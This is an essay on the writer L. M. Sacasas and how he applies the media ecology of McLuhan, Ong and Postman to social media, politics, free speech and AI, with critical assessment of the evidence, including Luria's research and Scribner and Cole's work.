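# L. M. Sacasas and the Media Ecology of McLuhan, Ong and Postman

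## Sacasas and the three media theorists he builds on

L. M. (Michael) Sacasas is an American essayist who writes about technology and the moral life, mainly in his newsletter *The Convivial Society*. Much of his thinking comes from media ecology, the study of how communication media, as environments, shape perception, thought and society, whatever content they carry. The field's leading figures are Marshall McLuhan, a Canadian professor of literature, Walter Ong, an American Jesuit priest and literary scholar, and Neil Postman, an American education scholar and critic of television. All three did their main work before social media existed, and Sacasas has spent more than fifteen years applying it to later technologies, most recently AI.

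### From the blog to the newsletter

Sacasas came to the subject through theology. He took a master's degree in theological studies in 2002, and during his theological education he read *The Way of the (Modern) World*, in which the sociologist Craig Gay asks why many Christians profess a faith that barely touches their daily lives. Gay looks for the cause in economic, political and technological structures, which form people's habits before they have thought about them, rather than in a lack of knowledge or teaching, which is a familiar explanation. In an interview with Sam Pressler in early 2026, *Achieving independence for the sake of mutual interdependence*, Sacasas said that he took up technology partly because he wanted to close the gap between faith and daily life in his own case. This motive helps explain why he writes about what sort of person a device's user becomes and seldom about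 whether the device works well.

Gay's book led Sacasas to Hannah Arendt, Lewis Mumford and Jacques Ellul. He already believed that tools shape what people do and want, and he says the media ecologists Postman, McLuhan and Ong taught him that tools also shape what people perceive.

He started a blog, *The Frailest Thing*, in 2009, the year he began a doctorate at the University of Central Florida, and at first used it to think aloud about his reading. The title comes from Pascal, who wrote that only life, the frailest thing in the world, stands between us and heaven or hell. Sacasas took the blog's motto from McLuhan, who said there is "absolutely no inevitability" as long as people are willing to contemplate what is happening. He drew on media ecology throughout the posts. In *Media Ecological Perspective on Free Speech*, for instance, he suggested that the ideal of nearly unlimited free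 speech owes something to print. He never finished his dissertation, which was to centre on Arendt. He closed the blog in November 2019, remarking that it had peaked in the summer of 2015 (Sacasas, 2019), and gathered 100 posts, a little over a tenth of the total, into an e-book.

By then the editor of The New Atlantis, an American magazine about technology and society, had approached him, and he published four essays there between 2018 and early 2020. He also started the newsletter in 2018, according to Lost Prophets, a podcast that interviewed him. Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* interviewed him too, because of his list of 41 questions to ask about any technology, including ovens and alarm clocks. He still has a day job, as executive director of the Christian Study Center of Gainesville, Florida, which runs lectures, reading groups and a coffeehouse for people at the nearby university.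 Its *Fall Programs* (2026) include a weekly class he teaches called "You Are Not a Machine".

Sacasas publishes the newsletter irregularly. After some months of silence in 2025, he returned with *Out of the Wilderness*, where he wrote that the question of technology, if pursued far enough, "simply becomes the question of the human". He then published three issues in June 2026, all on AI. *Do Not Resign From Life* argues that people should go on doing what gives them joy even where a machine does it as well, just as the swallow-tailed kite has no reason to stop flying because aircraft fly faster. *AI Is Not Conscious, But It Is Becoming Our Unconscious* followed two weeks later, and *Your AI Is Not a Tool*, published on 22 June, describes AI as an environment that its users live inside.

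### Illich and Ellul

Sacasas's other main sources are Jacques Ellul and Ivan Illich, and the name *The Convivial Society* honours a book by each. Ellul, a French sociologist and Protestant lay theologian, argued in *The Technological Society* (1954, in English 1964) that the search for the most efficient method had taken over every part of modern life. Illich, an Austrian-born Catholic priest who left the active priesthood in 1969, learned from Ellul. He argued in *Tools for Conviviality* (1973) that tools and institutions make people dependent on them once they outgrow a human scale, and he used "convivial" for tools that leave their users more capable.

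In his interview with Pressler, Sacasas gives the example of satellite navigation. Each trip with it makes drivers feel more powerful, but after enough trips they cannot cross town without it. A map and compass require some skill, which people develop by using them. None of this is specific to communication. Illich and Ellul gave Sacasas an account of dependence and scale, but he needed the media theorists to explain what happens to the mind and the senses.

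### Media ecology and its name

The newsletter's self-description, which Newsletterly's *The Convivial Society* reproduces, mentions only "a sprinkling of media ecology" on top of the history and philosophy of technology. But when Sacasas introduced a recorded conversation with Andrew McLuhan, Marshall's grandson and the director of the McLuhan Institute, he said that McLuhan, and others such as Postman and Ong who built on McLuhan's work, "became a cornerstone" of his own thinking about media and technology. The stronger statement fits the essays better. He also said that he could not recall how he first came across McLuhan, but thought it was probably through Postman. If so, he first met McLuhan's ideas through a moralist, which may be why he has never treated them as neutral observations.

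The name "media ecology" is newer than most of the field's ideas. *Media ecological orientations to philosophy and philosophical problems* (2017), the introduction to a special issue of the *Review of Communication*, traces the name to a 1967 discussion among Marshall McLuhan, his son Eric and Postman. Postman was using it in public talks by 1968, and in 1971 he set up a doctoral programme in media ecology at New York University. The Media Ecology Association was founded in 1998. Members of the field also count much earlier thinkers among their predecessors, including Plato, who wrote in the *Phaedrus* that writing would make people forgetful.

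Postman's short definition of media ecology was "the study of media as environments". The word "ecology" implies a comparison with nature. A new species in a pond alters how all the others live, and a new medium is supposed to act on a society in the same way. Stephens (2014), in *Toward a More Substantive Media Ecology*, objects that talk of media "ecologies" can hinder properly ecological thinking about communication, and holds Postman more responsible for the habit than McLuhan.

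### What a message says and what a medium does

An example helps explain the idea of an environment. A daughter has accepted a job abroad and has to tell her parents. She can write or telephone, and her words may be nearly the same either way, so anyone who studied only the words would see little difference between the two.

But she writes the letter alone, and she can tear up the first draft. Her parents read it days later, out of her sight, and have time to be upset and get over it before they answer. They can keep the letter and read it again in ten years. The call interrupts dinner. Her mother hears the hesitation in her voice and has to answer at once, and whatever she says is gone when they hang up.

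Suppose a whole country gives up letters for telephone calls. People start to expect an answer the same day, and a week's silence begins to suggest a quarrel. Grown children move further from their parents because they can still talk on Sundays, and biographers have no letters to read. These changes don't depend on what anybody says on the telephone, and they affect even people who dislike telephones and hardly use them.

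Media ecologists mean this last feature when they call a medium an environment. *Media ecological orientations to philosophy and philosophical problems* states that once a medium is dominant, it matters little whether any one person uses it. A person can be illiterate, for example, only in a society where other people read. Sacasas gives a more personal example in an interview with Zachary Davis, *What Are People For*. Someone who carries a camera everywhere begins to see a walk as a series of possible pictures, even if the camera stays in their pocket.

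The telephone story is plausible but doesn't prove much. Children also move abroad because of wages and cheap flights, and a historian would have to separate those causes from the telephone before crediting it. Media ecologists have often been slower to do this than their critics would like.

### McLuhan, Ong and Postman

Marshall McLuhan (1911–1980) taught English at the University of Toronto, and his main book is *Understanding Media* (1964). His central claim is that a medium's form matters more than its content, which he summed up as "the medium is the message". In a passage that Sacasas quotes on the blog, McLuhan defines the "message" as the "change of scale or pace or pattern" that a medium brings into human affairs. By that definition, the message of the telephone is a change in family life, such as children living far away and calling on Sundays, and the news a daughter gives on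 the call is only content. McLuhan liked to overstate this claim. He wrote that content matters about as much as the stencilling on the casing of an atomic bomb. This is false if taken literally, since a letter with bad news affects its reader because of what it says. It is much harder to dismiss as a claim about what changes a society over decades. McLuhan exaggerated deliberately, to make readers notice surroundings they had stopped seeing.

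Walter Ong (1912–2003) studied under McLuhan at Saint Louis University and later taught there. In *Orality and Literacy* (1982) he argued that writing restructures consciousness, so that people who grow up with it think differently even when they have no text in front of them. He began with cultures that have never known writing, a condition he called primary orality. In such a culture a word is an event, a sound passing between people face to face, and knowledge lasts only as long as people keep repeating it. Writing turns the word into a thing that stays in place. The writer works alone for absent readers, can go back over a sentence, and can set two statements side by side to see whether they agree. Ong thought this practice gives rise to literacy, by which he meant, broadly, the habits of mind and society that writing and print bring about, including a greater capacity for introspection.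 He thought that radio and television had since produced a "secondary orality", an idea Sacasas applies to social media.

Neil Postman (1931–2003) trained in English education and spent his career at New York University. His best-known book, *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985), is about what happened to American public life when television displaced print. Its central argument is that television turns whatever it carries, including politics and religion, into entertainment. Postman also thought that some media cannot convey certain kinds of content at all. "You cannot use smoke to do philosophy," he wrote of smoke signals, and he thought the same of political philosophy on television. These views are close to McLuhan's, but Postman differed from him in insisting that media must be judged morally. In an address to the Media Ecology Association's first convention, in 2000, he said he saw no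 point in studying media outside a moral or ethical context. *Technopoly* (1992) extends his moral judgement of television to a whole society that has submitted to its technology.

### Where they differ

McLuhan, Ong and Postman did different kinds of work, so a reader who wants to disagree with them has to argue differently against each. They are easy to conflate because they shared a vocabulary and, to some extent, a circle of friends.

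McLuhan said he was training perception. In a 1972 letter to the publisher of the *Financial Times of Canada*, he complained that it was hard to convince people he was "not dealing with ideas but with perceptions". He added that people panic when someone invites them to change their habitual ways of seeing and hearing. Sacasas calls the letter one of the clearest statements of McLuhan's project. McLuhan's focus on perception makes him difficult to refute, because a reader who tries one of his remarks and notices nothing new has a reason to put the book down but has not shown that any statement in it is wrong.

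Ong wrote history, and anthropologists and historians can check his claims against cases. These claims were about what people in oral cultures could and could not easily do, and what changed when they learned to write. Postman passed judgement on media, which required a premise about what public debate or education is for, and no study of media can supply that premise. Someone could accept everything he reported about television and still think the country no worse for it. *Thinking through media ecologies* (2013) places McLuhan and Ong together in a "Toronto School" and treats Postman's New York school as a "more critical and pessimistic" adjunct to it. That description is fair to Postman, but grouping Ong with McLuhan obscures how much Ong's patient scholarship differs from McLuhan's aphorisms.

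Sacasas moves among these ways of working, sometimes within a single post. When the US National Security Agency surveillance scandal broke in 2013, he wrote about privacy and began with Ong's history of print. Printed books were small enough to carry into a quiet corner, and reading, once a social activity in which one person read aloud to others, became solitary and then silent. People who read this way came to think of the mind as an inner space that belonged to them. Historians sometimes also credit print with Protestantism, democracy and the modern individual. Sacasas thinks print was almost certainly involved in each but almost certainly not the sole cause of any.

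He then reports that McLuhan and Ong seemed to expect electronic media to transform or end the idea of privacy, and he grants that social media could be taken as proof that they were right. Sacasas next asks whether people can do without privacy, which is Postman's kind of question, and he answers it from the Book of Genesis. Adam and Eve are naked and unashamed until they lose their innocence, and then they cover themselves, because being wholly visible now makes them wholly vulnerable. In the world after Eden, he argues, intimacy has to grow slowly out of trust, and it needs some shelter to do so. He therefore hopes that privacy will outlast the print culture that helped to form it. His argument depends on a theological premise, and a reader who does not share it could accept all of Ong's history and still not regret the loss of privacy.

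## Ong's orality and literacy applied to social media

Sacasas begins with Ong when writing about social media, as he does with privacy. For more than a decade, he has used Ong's distinction between oral and literate cultures to explain why arguments on social media are so bitter and so seldom end. His explanation depends on three terms that other writers often use loosely, so Ong's own definitions come first.

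### Ong's three terms

In *Orality and Literacy* (1982), Ong defined primary orality as the orality of a culture "totally untouched by any knowledge of writing or print". A village where nobody can read but everyone has seen a letter does not meet this definition, and Ong thought that hardly any culture still did.

Ong derived the traits of oral cultures from the nature of sound. By the time a speaker reaches the end of the word "permanence", the beginning has gone. People who cannot look anything up therefore preserve what they need in rhythms, proverbs and stock phrases, and forget what no longer matters. Around 1900 the British recorded a tradition among the Gonja, in what is now Ghana, that the founder of their state had seven sons, each of whom ruled one of its seven divisions. Sixty years later two of the divisions had disappeared, and the Gonja told of five sons. Speech in oral cultures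 also tends to be combative, or "agonistic" in Ong's term. Speakers face their listeners and use proverbs or boasts to challenge someone present to outdo them.

Ong gave no such formula for literacy, and later wrote in *Orality-Literacy Studies and the Unity of the Human Race* (1987) that literacies vary too much for a simple definition. But he insisted that merely living among readers does not change how people think. They have to absorb writing so thoroughly that they organise even their speech as they would a text.

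Secondary orality, the new prominence of speech through telephone, radio and television, could not exist without writing and print. A newsreader talks to millions, but usually from a script. Broadcasting makes its listeners into a group, as a storyteller does, but the group is vastly larger and more self-conscious. Members of an oral culture were group-minded because they knew no other way, whereas modern listeners have learned to turn inward and then decide to be sociable.

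Ong compared the Lincoln–Douglas debates of 1858 with presidential debates on television. Abraham Lincoln and Stephen Douglas spoke themselves hoarse outdoors, before noisy crowds of up to 15,000. Television candidates stood in small booths and exchanged short, polite remarks. Ong concluded that electronic media "do not tolerate a show of open antagonism". That was a reasonable claim in 1982, but open antagonism is common on Twitter.

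### "The Inescapable Town Square"

In *The Inescapable Town Square*, an essay for a New Atlantis symposium on the ruin of online debate, Sacasas (2019) tries to update Ong's ideas. He accepts the usual explanations for this ruin, that the platforms harvest data, reward outrage and are too big to edit. But he thinks critics who stop there still poorly understand what kind of medium social media is. He compares it with speech and print in four steps.

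Sacasas begins with memory. Writing relieved societies of the work of remembering, which weakened the hold of tradition and left individuals freer to think about themselves. Digital storage relieves people of far more of that work, since anyone can carry ten thousand searchable photographs in a pocket. Yet feeds show the newest posts first, and a post drops out of view almost as quickly as a spoken word fades. Sacasas quotes Evan Spiegel, a co-creator of Snapchat, who said that a girl who takes 10,000 photos a day isn't preserving images. "She's talking," he said. People therefore accumulate records that they made for the moment and have mostly forgotten. These records don't hold a community together, as ritual remembering did, or sustain a person's sense of self, as writing did in the age of print. But anyone can still find a ten-year-old remark and use it out of context in a current argument.

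Sacasas traces the quarrelling on social media to a change in presence. The distance between a writer and a reader cools the exchange, and the writer has to be exact because gesture and tone of voice can't help. People who post are also apart, but replies arrive within seconds. Sacasas describes an audience "whose immediate presence is constituted in time rather than space". Arguments regain the heat they have in person, but people can't see from each other's faces that a remark was a joke or that it hurt.

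Sacasas compares Harry Truman, who wrote angry letters to critics and opponents but did not send them, with Donald Trump, who posted his anger on social media. Truman's method works because writing a letter takes long enough for a temper to cool, with no opponent there to answer back and no crowd watching. The finished letter still needs an envelope, a stamp and usually a secretary before it is mailed, and the writer can put it in a drawer instead. A president with a phone types two lines, posts them, and has thousands of replies, many of them cheering, before he has calmed down. The replies give him a reason to write again, and his opponents feel they have to respond the same day.

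The contrast between Truman and Trump compares two men as well as two media. Truman did send one of his angry letters, in December 1950, to a music critic who had panned his daughter's singing, and the press got hold of it. Barack Obama had the same medium as Trump but seldom quarrelled on it. The example supports the narrower claim that posting removes almost all of the many chances to stop that an angry letter writer has.

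Social media also gathers people into groups, as speech does. Sacasas borrows a comparison from the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who wrote that encountering an opposing view online is less like reading it alone in a newspaper than like hearing it from the other team's fans while sitting among one's own. But social media users grew up literate, and they can't shed the self-awareness that came with reading and writing. They know they are performing for several audiences, some of them strangers. Ong called writing "the seedbed of irony". Sacasas thinks this awareness of performing explains why so much online speech is ironic, and why people who are tired of irony sound strained when they try to be sincere.

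Ong thought print gave readers a sense that a text was finished, because once a printer had locked up the type, changes were difficult and thousands of identical copies went out. An online controversy is never finished in this way. Someone can always reply to it or revive it from the archive a year later. People used to leave the marketplace or the assembly and go home, but Sacasas argues that both now surround them wherever they go, so advice to log off does not help much. He says there is "no clear solution".

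### Why this is not a return to oral culture

Sacasas says that digital media "scramble" Ong's categories. A post resembles writing in that it lasts and its author is absent, but it is also fleeting and open to instant reply, like speech. He thinks people who communicate this way combine "the weaknesses of each medium while losing their strengths". Writing about electronic media in 1982, Ong thought that broadcasters dulled antagonism and preserved print's sense of closure, whereas Sacasas finds sharp antagonism and no closure online. His account therefore revises Ong's and treats social media as more than another case of secondary orality.

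Sacasas had been closer to that view a few years earlier. After the 2016 election, several writers used Ong to explain Trump, whose nicknames for his rivals resemble Homer's stock epithets, and the political theorist Danielle Allen suggested that the United States was moving from a text-based to an oral culture. Sacasas answered that any such culture would be something like secondary orality, because people cannot erase their knowledge of text or stop depending on it. He also wondered whether "orality" was the right word for an internet so full of images. By 2019 he had added a social argument. Oral cultures were small, settled and fairly uniform communities, and an account with followers in forty countries does not recreate those conditions. Habits formed by print survive alongside newer ones, and Sacasas (2020) named the two publics the Analog City and the Digital City.

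Other writers do describe a return to orality. In *The Return to Orality*, a short essay in the magazine *The Drift*, Marz criticises three of them, Derek Thompson, Joe Weisenthal and James Marriott, for using Ong to warn that society is sliding back to a pre-literate state. Marz points out that Ong's main theme was that speech and writing have been entangled ever since writing began. Ong told interviewers in 1996 that online writing reaches people through the eye and so "is not directly oral at all", and he proposed the term "secondary literacy" for it.

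Marz then argues that the internet has strengthened many effects of literacy. Early scribes used writing for lists and accounts, and technology companies now turn people's interests and conversations into written records and earn their revenue from them. People who used to phone for a taxi now type the order. Marz sees literacy as very much alive but controlled by employers and platforms, and says it has been "taken hostage". Ong would probably have agreed with much of this. He wrote in 1987 that electronics "builds up both orality and literacy", and he treated the computer as an extension of the linear analysis that began with writing.

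The main charge does not apply to Sacasas, since he says outright that going back is not an option. Ong's remark about the eye applies more to him, because he writes in his post on free speech that the dynamics of digital media are "more akin to those of orality than literacy", which is close to the view Ong was correcting.

### The free-speech argument

The post *Media Ecological Perspective on Free Speech* argues that words are a form of action in an oral culture. A blessing or a curse changes matters irrevocably, and the person it concerns is often present. Print turns words into marks that lie still on a page and look harmless, so people who picture words this way easily believe that anyone should be free to say anything. Digital media return words to a live exchange, where they quickly provoke action. Sacasas concludes that words then feel powerful and dangerous again, and nearly unlimited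 free speech no longer seems an obvious and unmixed good.

A famous passage in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) supports him. Mill held that the press should be free to say that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state may punish a man who says the same thing to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. A platform where a post can gather a crowd within an hour fits neither case.

The dates fit Sacasas's argument less well. Gutenberg was printing by the 1450s, and for the next two centuries rulers and churches licensed presses, banned books and burned some of the writers, so they plainly did not regard printed words as inert. England let its licensing law lapse only in 1695, and China and Korea printed for centuries without adopting any doctrine of free speech. Print alone therefore did not produce the doctrine. Religious division and fear of arbitrary government gave people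 more direct reasons to argue for it. Print may still have been necessary, or may have made the doctrine feel natural once people held it. Sacasas claims little more than this, saying only that free speech is "historically correlated" with print.

His claim about the present also has alternatives. People may have grown warier of free speech because online words now do more harm, for instance when a thousand strangers write to someone's employer, rather than because words have come to feel different. Balkin (2023), who teaches First Amendment law, argues that the "algorithmic society" undermines the usual justifications for free speech, and that anyone who wants to reform digital media must reform the economic system behind it. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to compare people of the same age, education and politics who read and argue in different media. Sacasas makes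 no such comparison, so he has described something that accompanies doubts about free speech without showing that it causes them.

Even if print were shown to be the reason the principle appeals to people, the principle could still be correct. Robert Mark Simpson, a philosopher who writes about free speech, agrees that the format of communication matters but concludes instead that a society needs a good mix of formats.

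### The evidence on oral and literate minds

In a 2026 post, Kevin Munger, a computational social scientist who studies digital media, credits "the great L.M. Sacasas" with interpreting the present through orality and literacy for over a decade. Munger writes that "there pretty much isn't any evidence" that a new oral culture is replacing a literate one, at least by the standards of his profession. He then questions those standards, arguing that scientific evidence is a concept that belongs to literary culture and that nobody can express so large a change in the language it is making obsolete.

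This defence concedes too much. If no evidence could count against the theory, then readers recognising their own feeds in it does not support it. Ong treated his subject as open to evidence and relied heavily on other people's fieldwork.

In one post, Sacasas discusses an essay in which Ong argues that the Romantics could love the mysterious because print had stored so much knowledge safely. Ong contrasts them with oral peoples, who he says "can think some thoughts and not others". Sacasas calls the thesis bold and elegant, but asks how sure anyone could ever be of what an oral culture could not have thought.

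Ong took his best evidence on this point from the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria, who travelled to Uzbekistan and Kirghizia in 1931 and 1932. Luria's *The Making of Mind* describes five groups: illiterate women in remote villages, illiterate peasants who farmed for themselves, women on short courses for kindergarten teachers, collective-farm workers who were often barely literate, and women at a teachers' school. His team held long conversations in tea houses and around campfires before introducing the tasks, which resembled local riddles. An assistant sat nearby taking notes, trying not to attract attention.

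The illiterate villagers called a circle a plate or a moon, while students at the teachers' school called it a circle. When the interviewers showed them a hammer, a saw, a hatchet and a log and asked which belonged together, the villagers kept the log, because the tools were no use without it. One interviewer said that all bears in the snowy far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there were. A typical reply was that the speaker had once seen a black bear and that each place had its own animals. The barely literate chairman of a collective farm said that, going by the interviewer's words, the bears there should be white. Ong concluded that even moderate literacy makes "a tremendous difference" to thought.

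But Luria's groups differed in much more than reading. The people who answered in abstract categories had often also been to school, or had planned harvests and shared out work on a collective farm, and Luria expected all of this to change their thinking. He even expected a change in the kindergarten trainees, who had almost no training in literacy. The illiterate villagers also did not live in a primary oral culture by Ong's own definition, since they had neighbours who could read. Cole (1976), in his *Foreword* to the English edition of Luria's study, doubted that anyone there had acquired a new way of thinking, and suggested that people had applied ways they already had to an unfamiliar kind of question. Ong answered this sort of objection by saying that unfamiliarity is "precisely the point", because such questions come from a world of texts. But they also come from schools, and Luria's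 interviews cannot separate the influence of schooling from that of texts.

Michael Cole and his colleague Sylvia Scribner were able to study literacy separately from schooling among the Vai of Liberia, who invented a script for their own language in the nineteenth century and pass it on without schools or professional teachers. Spinuzzi (2018), in *Reading :: The Psychology of Literacy*, notes that the two psychologists had Luria's expedition in mind when they designed their research. Scribner and Cole (1978), in *Literacy without Schooling*, report giving questionnaires and tests to more than 700 adults. People with more years of schooling did better, including on the sorting and reasoning tasks, but people who could read the Vai script did no better than people who could not read at all.

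Scribner and Cole then looked at how Vai readers use their script, which is mostly to write letters. They taught people a simple board game and asked them to explain it to someone who had never seen it. Men who knew the script gave far more information, both face to face and in a dictated letter. They nearly always began by saying what kind of game it was, much as Vai letter writers begin by stating their purpose. Vai writers also leave no gaps between words, so readers have to assemble words from a string of syllables. In a listening test, advanced readers understood sentences that a speaker had split into syllables better than everyone else did, but they had no advantage when he paused between whole words. Scribner and Cole concluded that literacy trains skills close to the uses people make of it, and that talk of "oral and literate modes of thought" does not suit any present-day culture.

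This weakens Ong's claim about individuals more than his claim about history. The Vai used their script for few purposes, and Scribner and Cole acknowledge that the effects could become general where people use writing for many purposes. They also warn against confusing literacy's effects over centuries with its effects on one person now. So Ong may be right about Europe after Gutenberg, although nobody can interview people from that period to check.

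Much of Sacasas's account of social media does not depend on Ong's claim that writing changed how people think. The speed of a reply, the size of the audience and the searchable archive would matter even if that claim were false. He does rely on it when he traces online irony to a self-consciousness produced by literacy, and when he says that print led people to imagine words as things. The Vai results suggest a more modest version of these claims. Vai letter-writers became good at informing an absent reader because they did it often, and people who write every day for quick approval from strangers may be acquiring habits of their own. Researchers could test this much as Scribner and Cole did, by giving frequent posters and people who rarely post the same task away from the screen.

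## Postman's Technopoly and the claim that new media remake a society

Ong wrote mainly about how writing affects people's minds, whereas Neil Postman thought a new medium changes almost everything about a society. In *Technopoly* (1992), Postman said that Europe fifty years after Gutenberg was a different Europe, not "old Europe plus the printing press." Sacasas starts from this remark in his fullest account of what the internet has done to politics.

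Postman thought the change spreads through institutions. Schools, for example, grew up around the printed book, and for four hundred years teachers held authority because they controlled access to what books contained. When television gives children another source of knowledge, the printed word matters less and so do teachers, though nobody decides to weaken them. Postman compared teachers who welcomed television to a blacksmith who welcomes the motor car and expects it to bring him business. He thought it a distraction to ask whether children learn mathematics better from computers or from textbooks, because anyone who asks this assumes that the school will stay the same.

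Postman suggested that television might in the long run end schoolteachers' careers, but the United States now employs more of them than it did in 1992. His example of Europe in 1500 is also weak, since most people there could not read and Luther had not yet begun the Reformation. Postman often moved from the claim that a new medium changes things beyond its immediate use, which is easy to accept, to the claim that it changes everything, which is much harder to show.

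Postman wrote that new technologies alter the things people think about, the things they think with, and the community in which their thoughts develop. His wording closely follows the communication scholar James Carey's earlier summary of Harold Innis, the Canadian economic historian who influenced McLuhan. The telegraph changed what people thought about by letting newspapers report distant events every day, so readers began to follow crises they could do nothing about. People think with symbols, which differ between media. A pamphlet lets readers follow an argument in order, while a television picture stirs feelings without words. Community matters because people form opinions partly by imagining how others will respond, and a villager and a television viewer imagine different listeners.

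### Three stages and too much information

Postman defined Technopoly through a history in three stages. In a tool-using culture, religion and custom govern how people use their tools. Jonathan Haidt's introduction to Trousdale's *The Price of Mass Amusement* mentions one of Postman's examples, the samurai, whose code of honour restricted how they used their swords.

In a technocracy, tools begin to compete with tradition. Galileo's telescope gave people reasons to doubt the astronomy the Church taught, and factories later reorganised work around machines. But tradition kept much of its authority. A mill owner in nineteenth-century America could time his workers to the minute on Saturday and still close the mill for the Sabbath. The New Atlantis's obituary of Postman describes this period as an uneasy tension between the technological and traditional outlooks.

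The tension ends in Technopoly, because people no longer take the older outlook seriously. Postman thought the United States reached this stage in the early twentieth century, and he found its first clear statement in Frederick Taylor's *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911). Taylor wanted engineers to measure each task in a factory and replace the workers' judgement with calculated rules. In a Technopoly people apply the same thinking to schools, medicine and politics. The alternatives become "invisible and therefore irrelevant", in Postman's words, without anyone having to ban them. He also blamed scholars. In a passage that Rollins College's *Postman's Thesis* reproduces, he says that a century of scholarship had made people lose confidence in their beliefs while technology kept succeeding.

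Postman thought an excess of information helped bring this about. Societies need institutions that keep most information out. A court refuses to hear irrelevant evidence, and a school curriculum omits nearly everything there is to know. Print, the telegraph, broadcasting and the computer each increased the supply of information until such institutions could no longer sort it. People then turned to experts, bureaucracies and more machines for help, and these produced even more information.

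Postman also thought that people without a settled view of the world cannot tell when a claim is implausible. He used to tell colleagues who had not seen the morning paper that scientists had linked jogging to reduced intelligence, and most of them believed him or at least did not object. This is weak evidence, because people often politely let a colleague's odd remark pass.

Postman's remedy was education. In *Amusing Ourselves to Death* he wrote that no medium is excessively dangerous if its users understand its dangers, and that "to ask is to break the spell". *Technopoly* ends by proposing a curriculum in which pupils would learn the history of every subject, including technology, so that nothing around them would seem natural or inevitable.

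### The Analog City and the Digital City

In *The Analog City and the Digital City*, published in The New Atlantis in 2020, Sacasas applies Postman's remark about Europe to his own country. Fifty years after the invention of the internet, he writes, "we do not have old America plus the Internet". He takes the idea of two cities from Augustine, who divided humanity into the faithful and the faithless. The two groups used the same roads and served in the same army but had different loyalties. Print and broadcasting formed the people of the Analog City, and constant connection forms those of the Digital City. Some people have lived in both, but a growing number have known only the Digital City. Sacasas dates the open conflict between the two cities to the 2010s, when smartphones made the connection constant.

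Sacasas uses Postman's three alterations to explain how the Digital City forms people, and says most about community. People online perform for an audience that includes automated systems as well as friends and strangers. Family, school and neighbours still influence people, but the online audience's likes and replies arrive at once and follow them everywhere.

People's audiences now know more about them. When Sacasas moved to a new city for his first job after college, nobody he met there could look through a list of his old friends. Today new acquaintances usually can. People have always adjusted their behaviour to their company, but now they can watch one another do it. They start to suspect that any public statement is a performance, so a politician who appeals to the common good sounds like someone managing an image.

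Place matters less too. Modern nations define citizenship by territory, whereas online communities bring together people who share a moment and may live anywhere. Sacasas expects this to weaken loyalty to the nation. He also thinks that people have stopped believing in the neutrality of the press, universities and courts. In his view, they lost this belief as they sorted themselves into ever narrower groups and then met in forums where nothing held the groups together, not because anyone argued them out of it.

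The timing is a problem for this last claim. The share of Americans who trusted the federal government fell from about three in four in 1964 to about one in four by 1980, well before most people had heard of the internet. Sacasas could answer that television had begun to undo the order that print built, as he says elsewhere in the essay. But he also counts television among the media that formed the Analog City, so it would have to have both supported the old order and helped cause its decline.

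### Why fact-checking disappoints

After the 2016 election many commentators called for more fact-checking, and Sacasas uses this as an example of how the two cities misunderstand each other. He argues that when information is scarce, people are fairly easy to persuade because they have little to check what they hear against. When it is abundant, they grow sceptical because the truth seems harder to find. When it is superabundant, anyone can find facts to support any view, and people begin to doubt that there is a truth to find.

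In 1960, a newspaper that printed a false story about stolen ballots could run a correction the next day, and most readers would see little to contradict the correction. Today, when a fact-checker shows that the video behind such a story comes from another country, other users can respond within an hour by posting the fact-checker's past mistakes, the names of its donors and a second video. Readers who already trusted the fact-checker accept the correction, but the others now have new reasons to distrust it. A correction works only where people accept someone as a referee, and Sacasas thinks superabundance has destroyed that acceptance. He adds that fact-checking may sometimes make things worse.

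Experiments support part of this. The political scientists Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. They reported in 2021 that the fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate and that most of the effect lasted more than two weeks. People who had given up on truth would not respond that way. But when Porter, Wood and two colleagues corrected statements by Donald Trump during the 2016 campaign, his supporters accepted many of the corrections and thought no less of him. Facts therefore still seem to persuade people, contrary to Sacasas's claim, but he seems right that corrections will not settle the political quarrel. The experiments may overstate how well fact-checking works, because the researchers showed corrections to people who might never have looked for them.

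### Where Sacasas leaves Postman

Postman defended print against images because he believed that reading requires people to follow and test an argument, which watching does not. Hossein Derakhshan, an Iranian-Canadian blogger, applied this belief to the internet in 2016. After six years in an Iranian prison, he had found that Facebook and Twitter had replaced blogs, and that the web had become centralised and full of pictures, like television. He blamed images for post-truth politics and urged people to read and write more.

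Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar and a frequent influence on Sacasas, disagreed with Derakhshan. He said that much of the damage in that year's election came from text and that Trump rarely tweeted pictures. Jacobs blamed platforms whose code rewards novelty, instant response and the rapid spread of lies. In the post "Orality and Literacy Revisited", Sacasas concluded that Jacobs was right but that Derakhshan was "not wrong", and pointed out that text is also visual. In his later essays, Sacasas mostly follows Jacobs, attributing online quarrels to the speed of replies and the presence of an audience, which affect words and pictures alike. Derakhshan's complaint has gained some force since then, because TikTok and its imitators consist almost entirely of video.

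Sacasas also disagrees with Postman about what people can recover from the past. In his last book, *Building a Bridge to the Eighteenth Century* (1999), Postman looked to the Enlightenment for ideas worth carrying forward. Sacasas thinks that appeals to "more facts, more science, more experts" no longer convince people because the conditions that made them convincing have gone. He finds some hope in this, since people who have given up the illusion of neutral systems may accept human limits and rediscover that they need virtues. But a defendant still needs an impartial court, however virtuous the neighbours are, and Sacasas does not say what would replace the ideal of impartiality there.

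Sacasas's 41 questions are close to Postman's remedy because they rely on people noticing what they are using. By 2026 he had come to doubt that this kind of understanding was enough, and he now puts more weight on training perception.

### Is this technological determinism?

Postman came close to technological determinism, the view that technology by itself determines how a society develops. He allowed that a culture may keep a technology out, but wrote that once people let it in, "it plays out its hand".

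Sacasas rejects determinism in his 2020 essay, warning against "crassly deterministic just-so stories" and saying that he is not describing what digital media must do to American politics regardless of its ideologies and economy. Yet in the same paragraph he writes that nobody can radically transform a society's means of communication "without radically altering the character of the culture built upon it". He therefore treats radical cultural change as inevitable once the means of communication are transformed, and leaves open only its direction.

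Sacasas is more cautious in his post on privacy, where he treats print as one cause among several and suggests that some human needs survive a change of medium. He discusses Josh Harris, an internet entrepreneur who put himself and a group of volunteers under constant surveillance and suffered a breakdown. If privacy were only a habit people had acquired from print, they should be able to give it up without harm. One man's breakdown is weak evidence, but the argument, unlike determinism, sets a limit on what a medium can do to people.

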